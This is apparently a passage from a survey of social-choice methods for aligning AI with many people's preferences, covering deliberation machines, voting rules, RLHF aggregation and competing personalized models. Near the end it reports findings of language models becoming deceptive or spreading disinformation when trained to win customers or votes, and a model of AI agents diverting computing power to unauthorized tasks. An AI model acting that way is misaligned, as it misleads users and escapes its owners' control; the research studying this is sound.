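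Here $u_i$ is participant $i$'s predicted agreement, and $\alpha$ sets how much inequality counts against a statement. At $\alpha = 0$ the formula gives the average score. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, the formula ranks statements by Nash welfare, the product of everyone's scores. As $\alpha$ grows without limit, the formula approaches the lowest score.

The study involved 3,211 people in 746 groups, across training and testing. Participants preferred statements chosen by the average rule to those from an ordinary prompted language model more than 70% of the time. On questions that had divided a group, 41% of discussions produced at least one statement that every member at least somewhat agreed with. The statements also depended on whose opinions were included. When the researchers silently left out some participants' opinions, those participants rated the result about half a point lower on a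 seven-point scale than the others did.

The choice of welfare function made no reliable difference. Bakker and colleagues had people rate statements selected to maximize the average score, Nash welfare or the lowest score. They expected each function to do best on its own measure, but none did. The only clear difference was the opposite of what they expected, with the average rule producing a higher lowest rating than the rule designed to raise it.

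They suggest that the average rule already favored statements that dissenters could accept. The voting-age example shows how this can happen. For any $\alpha$ of zero or more, A's welfare is at most its average score of 4.67, while B's is at least its lowest score of 5. Every function in the family therefore picks B, while Schulze, a rule outside the family, picks A.

The training data may also have contributed to the null result. The reward model learned from pairwise comparisons, which don't supply the common zero point that Nash welfare and the lowest score need, so those two rules may have been applied to poorly aligned scores. The choice of rule could therefore still matter for a more divided group or a wider range of drafts.

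Participants agreed more with statements that the average rule had selected from several drafts than with single drafts from the same language model. For the later system, Tessler and colleagues found that the simulated election contributed more to endorsement than any other component.

### What happened in the discussions

The 2024 experiments involved 5,734 people in the UK. To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers recruited 439 people in 75 groups and made one member of each group the mediator, who earned a bonus for each statement the group preferred. Participants chose the machine's statement 56% of the time. Its statements averaged about 20 words longer, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length. The mediators had some training but weren't professionals, and this comparison left out the critique round.

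Critiques improved the statements. Across the three main samples, which had 1,692 participants, people preferred the revised statement to the first winner 64% to 68% of the time. To check that participants weren't just rewarding their own effort, the researchers ran another test in which all 245 participants wrote critiques. Statements from a version of the system that received the critiques still ranked higher than statements from a version that didn't.

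The researchers also asked people before and after the discussions whether they agreed with a position such as "taxes are too high", and measured group agreement as the gap between the shares on each side. The gap grew by 5.9 to 9.3 percentage points in the main samples. If one person in a group of five changes sides, the gap changes by 40 points, so the gain is roughly one net switch for every five discussions. Agreement didn't change among 372 people who only read and rated one another's opinions. It rose by about as much as in the main samples among 200 people chosen to represent the UK population.

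More agreement isn't necessarily better, since a minority could be giving in. The initial majority grew in 29% to 32% of discussions, and the initial minority grew in 20% to 26%.

To measure how much weight the statements gave each side, the researchers used a language model to place every opinion and statement on a line between "agree" and "disagree". In divided groups, the minority made up 29% of members on average. Its opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the statements revised after critiques. The revised statements therefore gave the minority more weight, even though people's own opinions moved more often toward the majority.

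The measure is rough, because an opinion's place on the line explained only about 41% of the variation in participants' stated positions. It is also an average, so it can hide groups in which the minority had no influence. Outside raters found no clear difference between the machine's and the human mediators' statements in whether they included the minority view.

### A guaranteed veto for minorities

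*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) objects that an average result doesn't guarantee protection for minorities. The Schulze method lets a slight majority override everyone else, as Ana and Ben override Cal, so any such protection has to come from the drafts.

They propose choosing from the proportional veto core, an idea from the economist Hervé Moulin. A coalition with a share $t$ of the group can block a statement if its members all prefer the same set of alternatives to it, and that set contains more than a share $1 - t$ of all the alternatives. With five participants and 16 drafts, one person can block a draft if they prefer at least 13 others to it, so each person can rule out their three least favorite drafts. At least one draft always survives.

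With only three statements, Cal can't block A, because Cal prefers exactly two thirds of the statements to it and would need more than two thirds. A fourth statement that Cal prefers to A would let Cal block it. The strength of a veto therefore depends on what the language model writes. Chooi and colleagues count this as an advantage over Schulze. Suppose a model writes 99 interchangeable neutral statements and one that insults a minority. If a slight majority prefers the insult, Schulze selects it, because 99 copies count no more than one. Under the veto core, even a small minority can block it. But the veto core requires someone to choose a source of statements that all sides accept as fair.

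They tested several rules on 100 simulated voters and 100 statements for each of six political topics, but gave each rule access to only 20 voters and 20 statements. The table shows how far, on average, the blocking condition has to be relaxed before no coalition can block the chosen statement, so lower values are better.

| Rule | Abortion | Average of six topics |
|---|---|---|
| Veto-based rule | 0.0008 | 0.0005 |
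| Borda count | 0.0075 | 0.0026 |
| Schulze | 0.0108 | 0.0047 |
| Most first choices | 0.0865 | 0.0337 |
| Random statement | 0.0609 | 0.0180 |

The veto-based rule unsurprisingly does best, since the measure is derived from the veto core. Schulze's figure is about ten times as high but still only half a percentage point, so serious failures were probably uncommon. GPT-5-mini simulated all the voters.

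Dropping the vote altogether can be much worse. When all the simulated voters were conservatives and the topic was abortion, a GPT model that read the 20 statements and wrote its own consensus scored 0.231, worse than a random statement (0.175) and the veto-based rule (0.001).

### Predicted votes and real ones

*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that the Habermas Machine infers preferences, while some other systems ask for them directly. In the voting-age example, A beats B two to one in the simulated election. But under the Bradley–Terry model, a one-point gap means Ana and Ben each have only a 73% chance of really preferring A. Cal almost certainly prefers B. If their choices are independent, A has about a 54% chance of winning a real vote against B.

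The participants' own votes can correct such an error only if B is on the ballot. Participants rank only statements that have already won a simulated election, so a consistent mistake about Ben could exclude B every time.

Tessler and colleagues (2026) expect the model to make larger errors for people who write in non-standard English or struggle to put their views into words. They suggest accounting for the model's uncertainty when combining votes, showing participants their predicted rankings so they can correct them, and asking follow-up questions when the model is unsure.

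In *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, Lazar and Manuali (2024) argue that some parts of the democratic process are valuable in themselves, so language models shouldn't automate them however good the results. They would keep the models out of formal decisions but allow them to support public discussion. Tessler and colleagues reply that the machine's statements are only proposals, which people can criticize, revise or reject. That fairly describes the experiments, where five people could read and rank every finalist statement. It would be less convincing for a group of thousands, because few people would check the result against what they had written.

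Other critics doubt that agreement is the right goal. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), the philosopher Alessandro Volpe argues that Habermas himself didn't think deliberation should be organized to produce consensus. In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Palomo Hernández (2025) objects that the design gives people a secondary role. The participants never speak to one another. Tessler and colleagues answer that a group statement can record disagreement, and that people may endorse it because they consider the process fair, even if they don't share every view in it.

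### Agents that vote for absent users

In later work, AI takes over more of the participant's role. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, fine-tuned language models to stand in for people in consensus-finding. They define a good representative as one that leads to the same group outcome the person would have. This standard is lenient in a single vote. An agent that swapped Ben's second and third choices would meet it, because A would still win.

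*Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) presents a public website where each user's agent interviews them, keeps notes on their views, and joins discussions while the user is away. The agents write and rank candidate statements, and the Schulze method picks the winner. By May 2026 the site had hosted 140 discussions with 159 agents.

Low and colleagues compared ten ways of producing a group statement from the same opinions. Two language models judged how often each agent's user would prefer the result to a simple one-step summary. The Schulze winner beat the summary 62% of the time according to one judge and 93% according to the other. Replacing Schulze with a Bradley–Terry ranking of the same votes lowered these figures only to 57% and 88%. As in the 2022 study, the rule seemed to matter little, but the test covered just ten discussions, and the results varied far more between judges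 than between rules.

The votes themselves may be a bigger problem. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes had an average similarity of 0.745, compared with 0.649 for opinions based on an interview about the topic, although only 33 opinions came from such interviews. In one discussion, 36 of 54 agents began with the same phrase. Users can correct anything an agent does for them, but of the 91 who had submitted an opinion through the site's own agents, only eight had ever revised one. When someone adds a statement, the site puts it in the middle of every existing ranking until each agent next reviews it, so the Schulze method also counts votes that nobody has cast or predicted.

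## Individual rewards and one shared decision

Habermolt's agents vote on the wording of a statement. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, had earlier used models of individual people to vote on who should receive donated food. They worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit that matches surplus food from shops with organizations such as food pantries and finds volunteers to deliver it. On a busy day a dispatcher had to place more than 100 donations by hand, and 20% of the recipient organizations ended up with 70% of the donations. When people disagree about where to send a carload of food, giving each person a different answer can't settle it, because the food can go to only one place.

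### Models that vote on food donations

The researchers built 23 models: three for the nonprofit's staff, eight for recipient organizations, six for volunteers and six for donors. Each participant compared 40 to 50 pairs of imaginary recipients, which differed in travel time, poverty rate, weeks since the last donation and a few other factors. The researchers used these choices to estimate how much weight the participant gave each factor.

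Fifteen participants also wrote their own scoring rules. When Lee and colleagues asked them which model represented them better, ten chose the fitted one and five chose their own. One staff member's two models differed because comparing pairs made her think about daily operations such as travel time, while writing rules led her to favor poverty and income. She chose the fitted model, but her case shows that an "individual reward" depends partly on how researchers elicit it.

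When a donation comes in, every model ranks all the eligible recipients, and the system combines the rankings using Borda count. The researchers chose Borda count, but they let the participants decide how much weight each group's votes should have. On average, the participants gave 46% of the voting power to the staff, 24% to recipient organizations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. Each of the three employees therefore had about eight times as much voting power as a donor. The system shows the twelve highest-ranked recipients to a dispatcher, who makes the final decision.

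When the researchers replayed 1,760 past donations, the half of recipient organizations that received least got about 20% of them under the combined model, compared with about 5% under the human dispatchers. The median trip fell from 6.15 miles to 5.5. The replay applied only some of the constraints that dispatchers face, so the improvement might be smaller in practice. The people who eat the food had no models of their own, and the researchers relied on recipient organizations to represent them.

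Lee and colleagues compared their system with human dispatchers and with random allocation, but not with other ways of combining the same 23 models. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues make that kind of comparison in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026), using the food data and three other datasets. They fit a reward to each person, then calculate how different rules for a single shared model would affect everyone.

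### The impact vector

Their setting is a stream of questions, each a choice between two options. A list of features describes each option, and $\alpha_z$ is the difference between the two lists for question $z$. Person $n$ has a list of weights $\theta_n$, so the first option is worth $\theta_n \cdot \alpha_z$ more to that person than the second. If the model picks the first option with probability $p_z$, the person's average gain over a model that flips a coin is

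$$U_n = \mathbb{E}_z\big[(p_z - \tfrac{1}{2})\,\theta_n \cdot \alpha_z\big] = \theta_n \cdot \psi, \qquad \psi = \mathbb{E}_z\big[(p_z - \tfrac{1}{2})\,\alpha_z\big]$$

The weights $\theta_n$ don't vary from question to question, so we can take them outside the average. This leaves the impact vector $\psi$, which lists how much more of each feature the model delivers than coin flips would. This vector is the same for everyone, and each person's welfare is the sum of its entries weighted by their $\theta_n$.

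Suppose a food charity's model faces two equally common questions. In one, recipient A's area has a poverty rate 10 points higher than B's, but A is 2 miles farther away, and the model picks A 90% of the time. In the other, C's area has a poverty rate 5 points higher than D's, but C is 6 miles farther away, and the model picks C 30% of the time. The impact vector is

$$\psi = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[0.4\,(10, 2) - 0.2\,(5, 6)\big] = (1.5, -0.2)$$

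Compared with coin flips, the model sends food to areas where the poverty rate is 1.5 points higher, and trips are 0.2 miles shorter. Someone who values each point of poverty at 1 and each mile at −1 gains 1.7. Someone who values them at 0.2 and −2 gains 0.7.

Working with $\psi$ makes a hard problem easy. Welfare depends on a model's parameters in a complicated way, because each probability $p_z$ is a logistic function of them. But the achievable impacts form a convex shape with flat sides, and welfare is linear on it. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that exactly one model produces each impact inside the shape, apart from changes to its parameters that affect no answers. Impacts on the boundary require certainty on some questions, which a logistic model can only approach. A developer can therefore choose an impact inside the shape first and then solve for the model that produces it.

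### One question and four rules

In the simplest case, there is a single question with two options, A and B. Compared with B, option A gives each person in a 75% majority 1 more unit of reward and each person in the 25% minority 4 fewer. If the model picks A with probability $p$, the expected reward is $p - \tfrac{1}{2}$ for each member of the majority and $-4(p - \tfrac{1}{2})$ for each member of the minority.

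| Rule | Chance of A | Majority | Minority | Mean welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rule | 0% | −0.5 | 2 | 0.125 |
| Majority vote | 100% | 0.5 | −2 | −0.125 |
| Sample an annotator | 75% | 0.25 | −1 | −0.0625 |
| Nobody below the coin flip | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average rule always picks B, because the minority's total loss from A (0.25 × 4 = 1) exceeds the majority's total gain (0.75 × 1 = 0.75). Sampling an annotator and following that person's choice picks A three times out of four, which gives a lower average reward than flipping a coin. If nobody may do worse than under a coin flip, the model has to flip the coin, since any other probability of choosing A hurts one group. Averaging requires comparing the majority's 1 with the minority's 4 on a common scale, but this last rule depends only on which option each person prefers.

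### Reasons to misreport

The example so far assumes that everyone reports their preferences honestly, but the average rule gives the majority a reason to exaggerate. If its members claim to gain 2 from A, the average favors A, and each of them gets 0.5 instead of −0.5.

The max-min rule has the same weakness. In the three-response example, it picks Y, which both groups value at 6. If the minority claims to value Y at 0, the lowest rewards for X, Y and Z become 0, 0 and 5, so the rule switches to Z, which the minority really values at 10. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the max-min method of Chakraborty and colleagues isn't strategyproof, meaning that an annotator can sometimes gain by misreporting. For another method, which maximizes a cautious estimate of the average reward, they show that one dishonest annotator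 can make the result almost arbitrarily bad. In their example, the annotator claims to care strongly about a feature that matters to nobody.

They also show that with $k$ annotators, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than $1/k$ of the best possible average reward without further assumptions about the problem. Their own method takes the median of the annotators' weights on each feature and uses cautious estimates. If three annotators give a feature weights of 1, 2 and 5, the third can claim 50 instead of 5 and the median will still be 2. The method is approximately strategyproof if policies can vary each feature independently, and the remaining incentive to lie shrinks as each annotator labels more comparisons. But the median doesn't reflect how strongly people feel. In the one-question example, the median is the majority's value of 1, so the model would always pick A.

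These incentives probably matter little for a paid crowdworker who will never use the chatbot. They matter more for participants who care about the outcome, such as a food pantry manager voting on who gets food.

### Random dictatorship

Random dictatorship completely removes the incentive to misreport. A person's report matters only if the lottery picks that person, and then an honest report gets them exactly what they want. This argument requires developers to fix each person's chance of being picked before seeing any reports.

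*Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (Gibbard, 1977) studied rules in which people's rankings determine the probability of each alternative. It showed that any strategyproof rule of this kind must be a random mixture of simpler rules, each of which either lets only one person affect the outcome or limits the outcome to a fixed pair of alternatives. If there are at least three alternatives and the rule must never choose one that everyone ranks below another, only random dictatorships are strategyproof.

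Wojtowicz and colleagues find that more voting rules are available in their setting, because it consists of separate two-way questions and everyone's rewards are linear in the features. Developers can settle each question with any rule in which extra support never hurts an option, including simple majority. A false vote can't help the person who casts it, because their welfare is a sum over the questions and the vote can only push the answer to that question away from the one they prefer. Random dictatorship is one of these rules, since it amounts to choosing each option with probability proportional to its votes.

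A literal random dictatorship would require a separate model for every person and a lottery to choose among them. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that one model can have the same effect on each person's welfare as the lottery. The lottery's impact is an average of achievable impacts, so it lies within the convex shape those impacts form, and a single model can match or approach it.

However, the single model needn't give the same answers as the lottery. Suppose the only feature is need, 75% of people always favor the needier recipient, and 25% always favor the less needy one. Two questions are equally common, and the recipients differ in need by 1 on the first and by 3 on the second. The lottery picks the needier recipient 75% of the time on both. A single model that gives need a weight of about 0.45 picks the needier recipient 61% of the time on the first question and 80% on the second. Averaged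 over both questions, the recipients it picks are as needy as those the lottery picks, so everyone's welfare is the same under either method.

Random dictatorship does not guarantee any fixed positive fraction of the best possible mean welfare, whatever chances the developers give people of being chosen. The loss can be large when a few people feel strongly and many others mildly prefer the opposite, as in the one-question example. It is small when people's weights are close to the average, because most possible dictators would make nearly the same choices. Gölz and colleagues could bound the loss for maximal lotteries partly because they required every utility to lie between 0 and 1, so no output could have a negative value.

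### What RLHF does on average

Wojtowicz and colleagues also use the impact vector to describe ordinary RLHF, which pools everyone's labels without recording who gave them. Let $\mu_z$ be the share of labels that favor the first option on question $z$. If rewards are linear in the features, fitting the Bradley–Terry model to the pooled labels sets this derivative to zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[\big(\mu_z - \sigma(\alpha_z \cdot \hat\theta)\big)\,\alpha_z\big] = 0$$

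If the deployed model picks the first option with the fitted probability $\sigma(\alpha_z \cdot \hat\theta)$, its impact vector is

$$\psi = \mathbb{E}_z\big[(\mu_z - \tfrac{1}{2})\,\alpha_z\big]$$

A system that draws a random annotator for each question and follows that person's answer has the same impact. Anonymous RLHF therefore has the same average effect on everyone as this system, provided each question is as common in training as in use. If annotators always choose what they value more, and each is equally likely to label any question, RLHF has the same effect as a random dictatorship in which every annotator has an equal chance of deciding.

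This result and the theorem that RLHF ranks responses by Borda count come from the same derivative, although they seem to conflict. In the Borda theorem, every response has its own adjustable score, so each response has its own feature in the impact vectors. If all pairs are equally common, the entry for a response is proportional to its Borda count minus one half. That is why the fitted model in the three-response example is wrong about each of X's comparisons but right about their average.

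The results differ in how the system uses the rewards. Wojtowicz and colleagues assume that the model chooses between two given options with the probabilities it learned, so a 25% minority keeps some influence over the answers. A chatbot, however, can produce any response, and developers usually train it to score highly. Halpern and colleagues point out that, without a penalty for drift, such a policy always returns the response with the highest Borda count. In the example, that response is X, so the quarter of annotators who wanted Z lose their influence during policy training, after the reward model has recorded their preference.

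The same difference explains why the two accounts differ on honesty. Siththaranjan and colleagues gave an example in which supporters of response A gain by ranking its main rival, B, below a less popular response, C, even though they prefer B to C. This works if the system returns only the overall winner. If the system also has to choose between B and C, the lie makes it choose C, which they like less.

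Even in the setting of Wojtowicz and colleagues, RLHF is strategyproof only if annotators always choose the option they value more. Otherwise, they can gain by acting more certain than they are. Under the Bradley–Terry model, for example, someone who answers as if a reward gap of 1 were 3 picks the option they prefer 95% of the time instead of 73%, which nearly doubles their influence on the model.

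Developers who know who gave each label could use the same formula to reach a different target. In the one-question example, the average reward gap is −0.25, which corresponds to picking A 44% of the time, but pooled labels from Bradley–Terry annotators favor A 55% of the time. Reducing the majority's share of the total label weight from 75% to 59% would lower that 55% to 44%, and ordinary training would then recover the average gap. Developers can't make this correction with anonymous labels because they can't tell which ones to reweight.

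### Floors and the weights behind them

A welfare floor sets a minimum for each person's welfare, and the developers then maximize the mean among the models that respect it. Because welfare is linear in $\psi$, each floor cuts a straight slice off the shape of achievable impacts. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the best remaining impact also maximizes a weighted sum of everyone's welfare:

$$\sum_n (w_n + \eta_n)\,\theta_n \cdot \psi$$

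Here $w_n$ is person $n$'s original weight, and $\eta_n$ is extra weight that can be positive only for someone whose welfare equals the floor.

In the one-question example, the floor protects the majority, which loses 0.5 under the average rule. Raising the majority's total weight from 0.75 to 1 makes its gain from A balance the minority's loss. The weighted sum then favors neither option, so the floor determines the probability of picking A. The extra weight of 0.25 is also the amount of mean welfare lost for each unit the floor rises. Lowering the floor from 0 to −0.1, for example, lets the model pick A 40% of the time and raises mean welfare from 0 to 0.025.

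Floors apply to a person's average over all questions, so a gain on one question can offset a loss on another. Suppose half of the questions are like the one above, and on the other half everyone gains 1 from the same option. A model that always picks the agreed option on those questions and B on the contested ones gives the majority an average of exactly 0 and the minority an average of 1.25. A floor of zero now permits B on the contested questions, which it blocked before, so it doesn't protect anyone on a particular question.

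Max-min is a special case in which developers set the floor as high as they can for everyone at once. The coin flip supplies the common zero point that comparisons lack, but it is a low standard. If one option is a correct dose and the other a dangerous one, a model can beat the coin flip and still be terrible. Developers can also limit each person's loss to, say, 5% of the most they could have gained. Rescaling a person's rewards doesn't change this limit, so it doesn't require comparing rewards between people, although maximizing the mean still does.

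Another constraint lets people accept a loss for a larger social gain. With a public-spirit parameter $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, a model is acceptable to a person if $(1 - \gamma)$ times the person's loss is no more than $\gamma$ times the rise in mean welfare. In the one-question example, always picking B lowers the welfare of each member of the majority by 0.5 and raises the mean by 0.125, so it is acceptable to them only if $\gamma$ is at least 0.8. If $\gamma$ is lower, the model has to flip the coin. As with a floor, the developer has to choose $\gamma$.

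### Four kinds of decision

Wojtowicz and colleagues applied these rules to four sets of human choices. In the kidney data, people chose which of two patients should get a transplant, given facts such as years on the waiting list and expected years of life gained. The food data came from 19 participants in Lee and colleagues' project. The trolley problems came from the Moral Machine, a website that asked visitors whom a self-driving car should spare. The chatbot data came from Community Alignment, a collection of more than 200,000 comparisons by people in five countries. The researchers kept the 2,387 annotators with at least 20 comparisons each and reduced every response to 15 readable features.

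The table shows how well each person's fitted reward predicted held-out choices, and how much a random dictatorship with equal chances loses compared with the average rule. The majority margin is the average gap between the shares of people on the two sides of a question, so it would be 1 if everyone always agreed.

| Data | Choices per person | Accuracy on new choices | Majority margin | Welfare lost by random dictatorship |
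|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 480 | 87.8% | 0.66 | 15.7% |
| Chatbot responses | 57 | 74.5% | 0.60 | 26.0% |
| Food donation | 45 | 79.5% | 0.52 | 31.0% |
| Trolley problems | 69 | 60.1% | 0.41 | 41.8% |

The worst case didn't occur in any of the four. Random dictatorship kept 58% to 84% of the average rule's gain over coin flips, and more where people agreed more. With firm choices, it also spread welfare more evenly than the other rules did.

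In the kidney and food data, people mostly agreed about which features were good but differed in how much each one mattered, while in the trolley and chatbot data they often disagreed about whether a feature was good. The lottery still lost more on food than on chatbot responses. People who all want to help poorer areas and keep trips short can disagree about whether to travel six more miles to reach an area with five more points of poverty.

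The trolley figure may overstate disagreement. On choices left out of the fit, the individual rewards had an average log loss of 1.005, whereas always predicting 50% would score 0.693. Their predictions were right slightly more often than chance but were far too confident. Errors of this size make people look more different than they are, which would lower the majority margin and make the lottery look worse.

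Among the 2,387 chatbot annotators, welfare varied widely under the average rule, RLHF and random dictatorship, and each left some people worse off than coin flips would. Welfare floors kept anyone from falling below a level the researchers set, but mean welfare fell as they raised that level. Most of this fall came from a small number of annotators whose floors were binding. Removing such a person from the data would make nearly everyone else better off, because the model could move back toward the average rule.

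These people are harder to identify. When the researchers estimated each person's effect on every other person from two random halves of the data, the two sets of estimates had a correlation of only 0.39 for the chatbot annotators and 0.08 for the trolley problems. The correlation was 0.90 for the kidney data, which had several hundred choices per person. Where the correlation is low, a developer might adjust a shared model to protect someone whose unusual reward is mostly estimation error.

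### What the calculations leave out

Linear rewards can represent some nonlinear preferences, because their features can include squares and products of other features. Wojtowicz and colleagues added squared terms, which improved both measures of fit only for the kidney data. If people's true rewards included the squared terms, using rewards without them to choose for people would lose 1.1% of welfare in the kidney data and 4.0% in the chatbot data.

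The choice of features is a bigger problem. If the 15 chatbot features omit something a person cares about, the calculation can place that person above the floor when they are actually below it. The guarantees are exact only if the features stay fixed while developers train a linear layer on top of them, but training a chatbot usually changes its internal features too.

Developers also have to know which questions people will ask. In the example with two kinds of question, the majority broke even because half of the questions were uncontroversial. If contested questions made up three quarters of actual use, the same model would leave the majority at −0.25. The researchers treated the recorded comparisons as the questions the model would face and calculated the effects without retraining a chatbot. The floors also cover only people with a fitted reward, so the guarantee can apply to 2,387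 annotators and still exclude millions of users.

Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives power to whoever sets the weights and floors, and they leave open who that should be. They add that anonymous RLHF already sets weights through the choice of annotators and harms some people more than others. In the one-question example, a company that hired equal numbers of annotators from the two groups would change A's chance from 75% to 50% without changing the algorithm.

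In the food project, participants could see the weights and each group's average model. One volunteer cared most about poverty, income and access to food, and noticed that the staff, who held 46% of the vote, gave these factors little importance. She told Lee and colleagues that this made her trust the organization less, though she still considered the algorithm fair because people had built it together.

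## Separate models for separate users

Some decisions have to be shared, such as where to send a carload of food, but most chatbot answers go to only one person. If everyone had a model that served them well, developers might not need to combine people's preferences at all. Two 2026 studies relevant to this idea reached different results. In a mathematical model of companies competing for users, personalization helps everyone. In a set of experiments where each user had their own AI agent, the group usually did worse than it would have with one agent for everybody.

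### Competition between biased providers

A personal model still comes from a company with its own interests. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) examines whether competition can make up for that when there is a single user. In its example, a doctor consults AI models sponsored by drug companies. Each model favors good treatments but also favors its sponsor's drugs. Suppose there are three companies and each model gives its sponsor's drugs a bonus of 0.3. Averaged over the models, every drug gets a bonus of 0.1, so the average ranks the drugs as the doctor would. The paper proves that such competition can serve the doctor about as well as a perfectly aligned model would. The match is less exact if the best treatment is exercise, which no company sells, because every drug then has an undeserved advantage of 0.1 over it.

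*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to many users who want different things. In its setup, each provider commits to a rule for how its model will converse. Each user then picks the model that serves them best, talks to it and takes an action. In the personalized version, a provider can set a different rule for each user, as a chatbot with accounts and memory can. In the anonymous version, everyone gets the same rule, as with a model that anyone can download.

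The main result requires a condition on the whole market. Let $F_{ji}(a_i)$ be how much provider $j$ likes user $i$'s action $a_i$. Leaving out constants and small errors, provider $j$'s payoff $V_j$ and user $i$'s payoff $U_i$ must have the form

$$V_j = \sum_i \lambda_{ji}\,F_{ji}(a_i), \qquad U_i = \sum_j w_{ji}\,F_{ji}(a_i)$$

where no weight is negative, and $\lambda_{ji}$ is positive whenever $w_{ji}$ is. A provider's payoff therefore splits into a separate part for each user, and each user's payoff is a weighted sum of what the providers want from that user. No provider has to be aligned with anyone.

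Under this condition, every user in the personalized market does about as well as they would with a perfectly aligned model. Suppose a user is doing worse than they would under the best rule that every provider could offer. If a provider offered that rule, the user would switch and $U_i$ would rise. Since $U_i$ is a weighted sum of the $F_{ji}$, at least one of them would also rise, so some provider would gain by making the offer. Personalization lets that provider make it without changing anything for its other users. The market can therefore be in equilibrium only when no such offer remains.

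The "perfectly aligned model" in this comparison has only the information that all the providers share. If only one company knows about a side effect of its drug, the theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone will hear about it.

### Two patients and two providers

An example adapted from one of the paper's proofs shows what personalization adds. Dana and Eli have the same illness, and only one of 20 treatments works. Both providers know which one, but the patients don't. The right treatment is worth 1 to a patient, doing nothing is worth 0.1, and a wrong treatment is worth 0. A random guess is worth 0.05 on average, so an uninformed patient does nothing.

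Provider 1 gets 0.25 if Dana takes the right treatment and 0.75 if Eli does nothing. Provider 2 gets 0.25 if Eli takes the right treatment and 0.75 if Dana does nothing. The market condition holds because Dana's payoff is 1 times what Provider 1 wants from her plus 0.1 times what Provider 2 wants from her, and Eli's payoff swaps the two weights.

| | Each patient | Each provider |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous, both providers stay silent | 0.1 | 0.75 |
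| Anonymous, either provider reveals the treatment | 1 | 0.25 |
| Personalized, each provider informs one patient | 1 | 0.25 |

With anonymous models, a provider can't inform one patient without informing the other. Revealing the treatment would cut its payoff from 0.75 to 0.25, so both providers can stay silent indefinitely. With personalized models, Provider 1 can gain 0.25 by telling only Dana, and Provider 2 can do the same with Eli. Both patients recover, and both providers end up with less than if they had stayed silent, much as in a price war. (If Dana would pass the advice on to Eli, Provider 1 would again prefer silence.)

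Collina and colleagues also show that a newcomer with unusual preferences can't weaken the guarantee for existing users in the personalized market. In an anonymous market, a provider may start withholding information from everyone to keep it from the newcomer.

To check whether the condition is realistic, they used opinion surveys, with demographic groups standing in for users and language models for providers. Weighted combinations of the models' answers matched each group's answers better than the best single model did, and adding models improved the match. Very conservative respondents were the hardest political group to match. The test didn't include competition for users, so it doesn't show how a market would behave.

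The theorem also assumes that users know which model serves them best. If they judge by what sounds appealing, competition can reward persuasion instead. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) found in simulations that training language models to win customers raised sales by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14.0%. Training them to win votes raised vote share by 4.9% and disinformation by 22.3%. This happened even when the models were instructed to stay truthful.

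### When one user's choice affects another

In the competition model, Dana's payoff depends on her own action and on which treatment works, but not on what Eli does. Only the providers' payoffs depend on everyone's actions. The proof requires that one user's action not affect another's payoff, because otherwise a better offer to one user could make another worse off. The theorem therefore covers users who want different things for themselves, but not cases in which one user's output harms another.

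Suppose 100 patients have a mild infection. An antibiotic raises a patient's own payoff from 0.1 to 1, but each course also breeds resistance that lowers the payoff of each of the other 99 patients by 0.01. Whatever the others do, each patient gains 0.9 by taking the drug, so a perfectly aligned personal model recommends it. If everyone follows that advice, each patient ends up with 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, less than the 0.1 they would have if nobody took it. A better personal reward model wouldn't help, since every model already gives its user the best advice for that user. Reserving the drug for serious infections would help, but it would mean overriding what individual patients want.

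*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that aligned agents can form a misaligned group, but notes that none of the experiments it cites began with agents known to be perfectly aligned. The antibiotic example needs no experiment because it assumes perfect alignment.

Markets don't reliably correct such effects either. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models firms whose AI agents can divert computing power to tasks the owners didn't authorize. Prices restrain the agents somewhat, because diversion makes the remaining useful work more valuable. But diversion also raises the risk of an economy-wide loss, and each investor ignores its own contribution to that risk.

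### One agent each, or one for everybody

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested what happens when people's AI agents have to share something. They built 77 scenarios in four simulated settings:

- **API key.** Between 4 and 16 researchers share an overnight budget for AI computing that is too small for all their jobs.
- **Merge queue.** Four programmers want fixes added to shared code before a deadline, but there aren't enough machines to test them all in time.
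- **Clinic.** Urgent patients call a fully booked clinic, so someone has to move routine appointments and rebook the displaced patients.
- **Personal assistant.** Between 4 and 16 people share a food order or a booking, and one of them has made a specific request.

In each scenario, the researchers compared a coordinator, a single agent that receives every user's request, with a team in which each user has a separate agent and the agents can message one another. The table gives the coordinator's score and then the team's, both in percent. The API key and merge queue scores are shares of the best achievable value, and the others are success rates.

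| Setting | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.6-sol | GPT-5.6-terra | Qwen3.8-max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| API key | 64 / 30 | 32 / 12 | – | – | – |
| Merge queue | 92 / 81 | 93 / 78 | – | – | – |
| Clinic, all facts in one call | 83.3 / 71.1 | 88.7 / 85.2 | 96.8 / 92.8 | 89.9 / 89.6 | 92.1 / 82.5 |
| Clinic, facts spread over calls | 84.6 / 70.2 | 59.6 / 44.8 | 92.6 / 56.9 | 70.2 / 44.9 | 76.3 / 67.9 |
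| Personal assistant | 88 / 44 | 75 / 37 | – | – | – |

The coordinator also honored the specific request about twice as often as the team with the two GPT models. In the API key setting, it won all 22 scenarios with usable data for Opus 5 and 18 to 22 of 25 for the other models, so teams did sometimes win. The clinic comparison may favor the coordinator, because the researchers selected scenarios that a Sonnet 5 coordinator could handle about 80% of the time.

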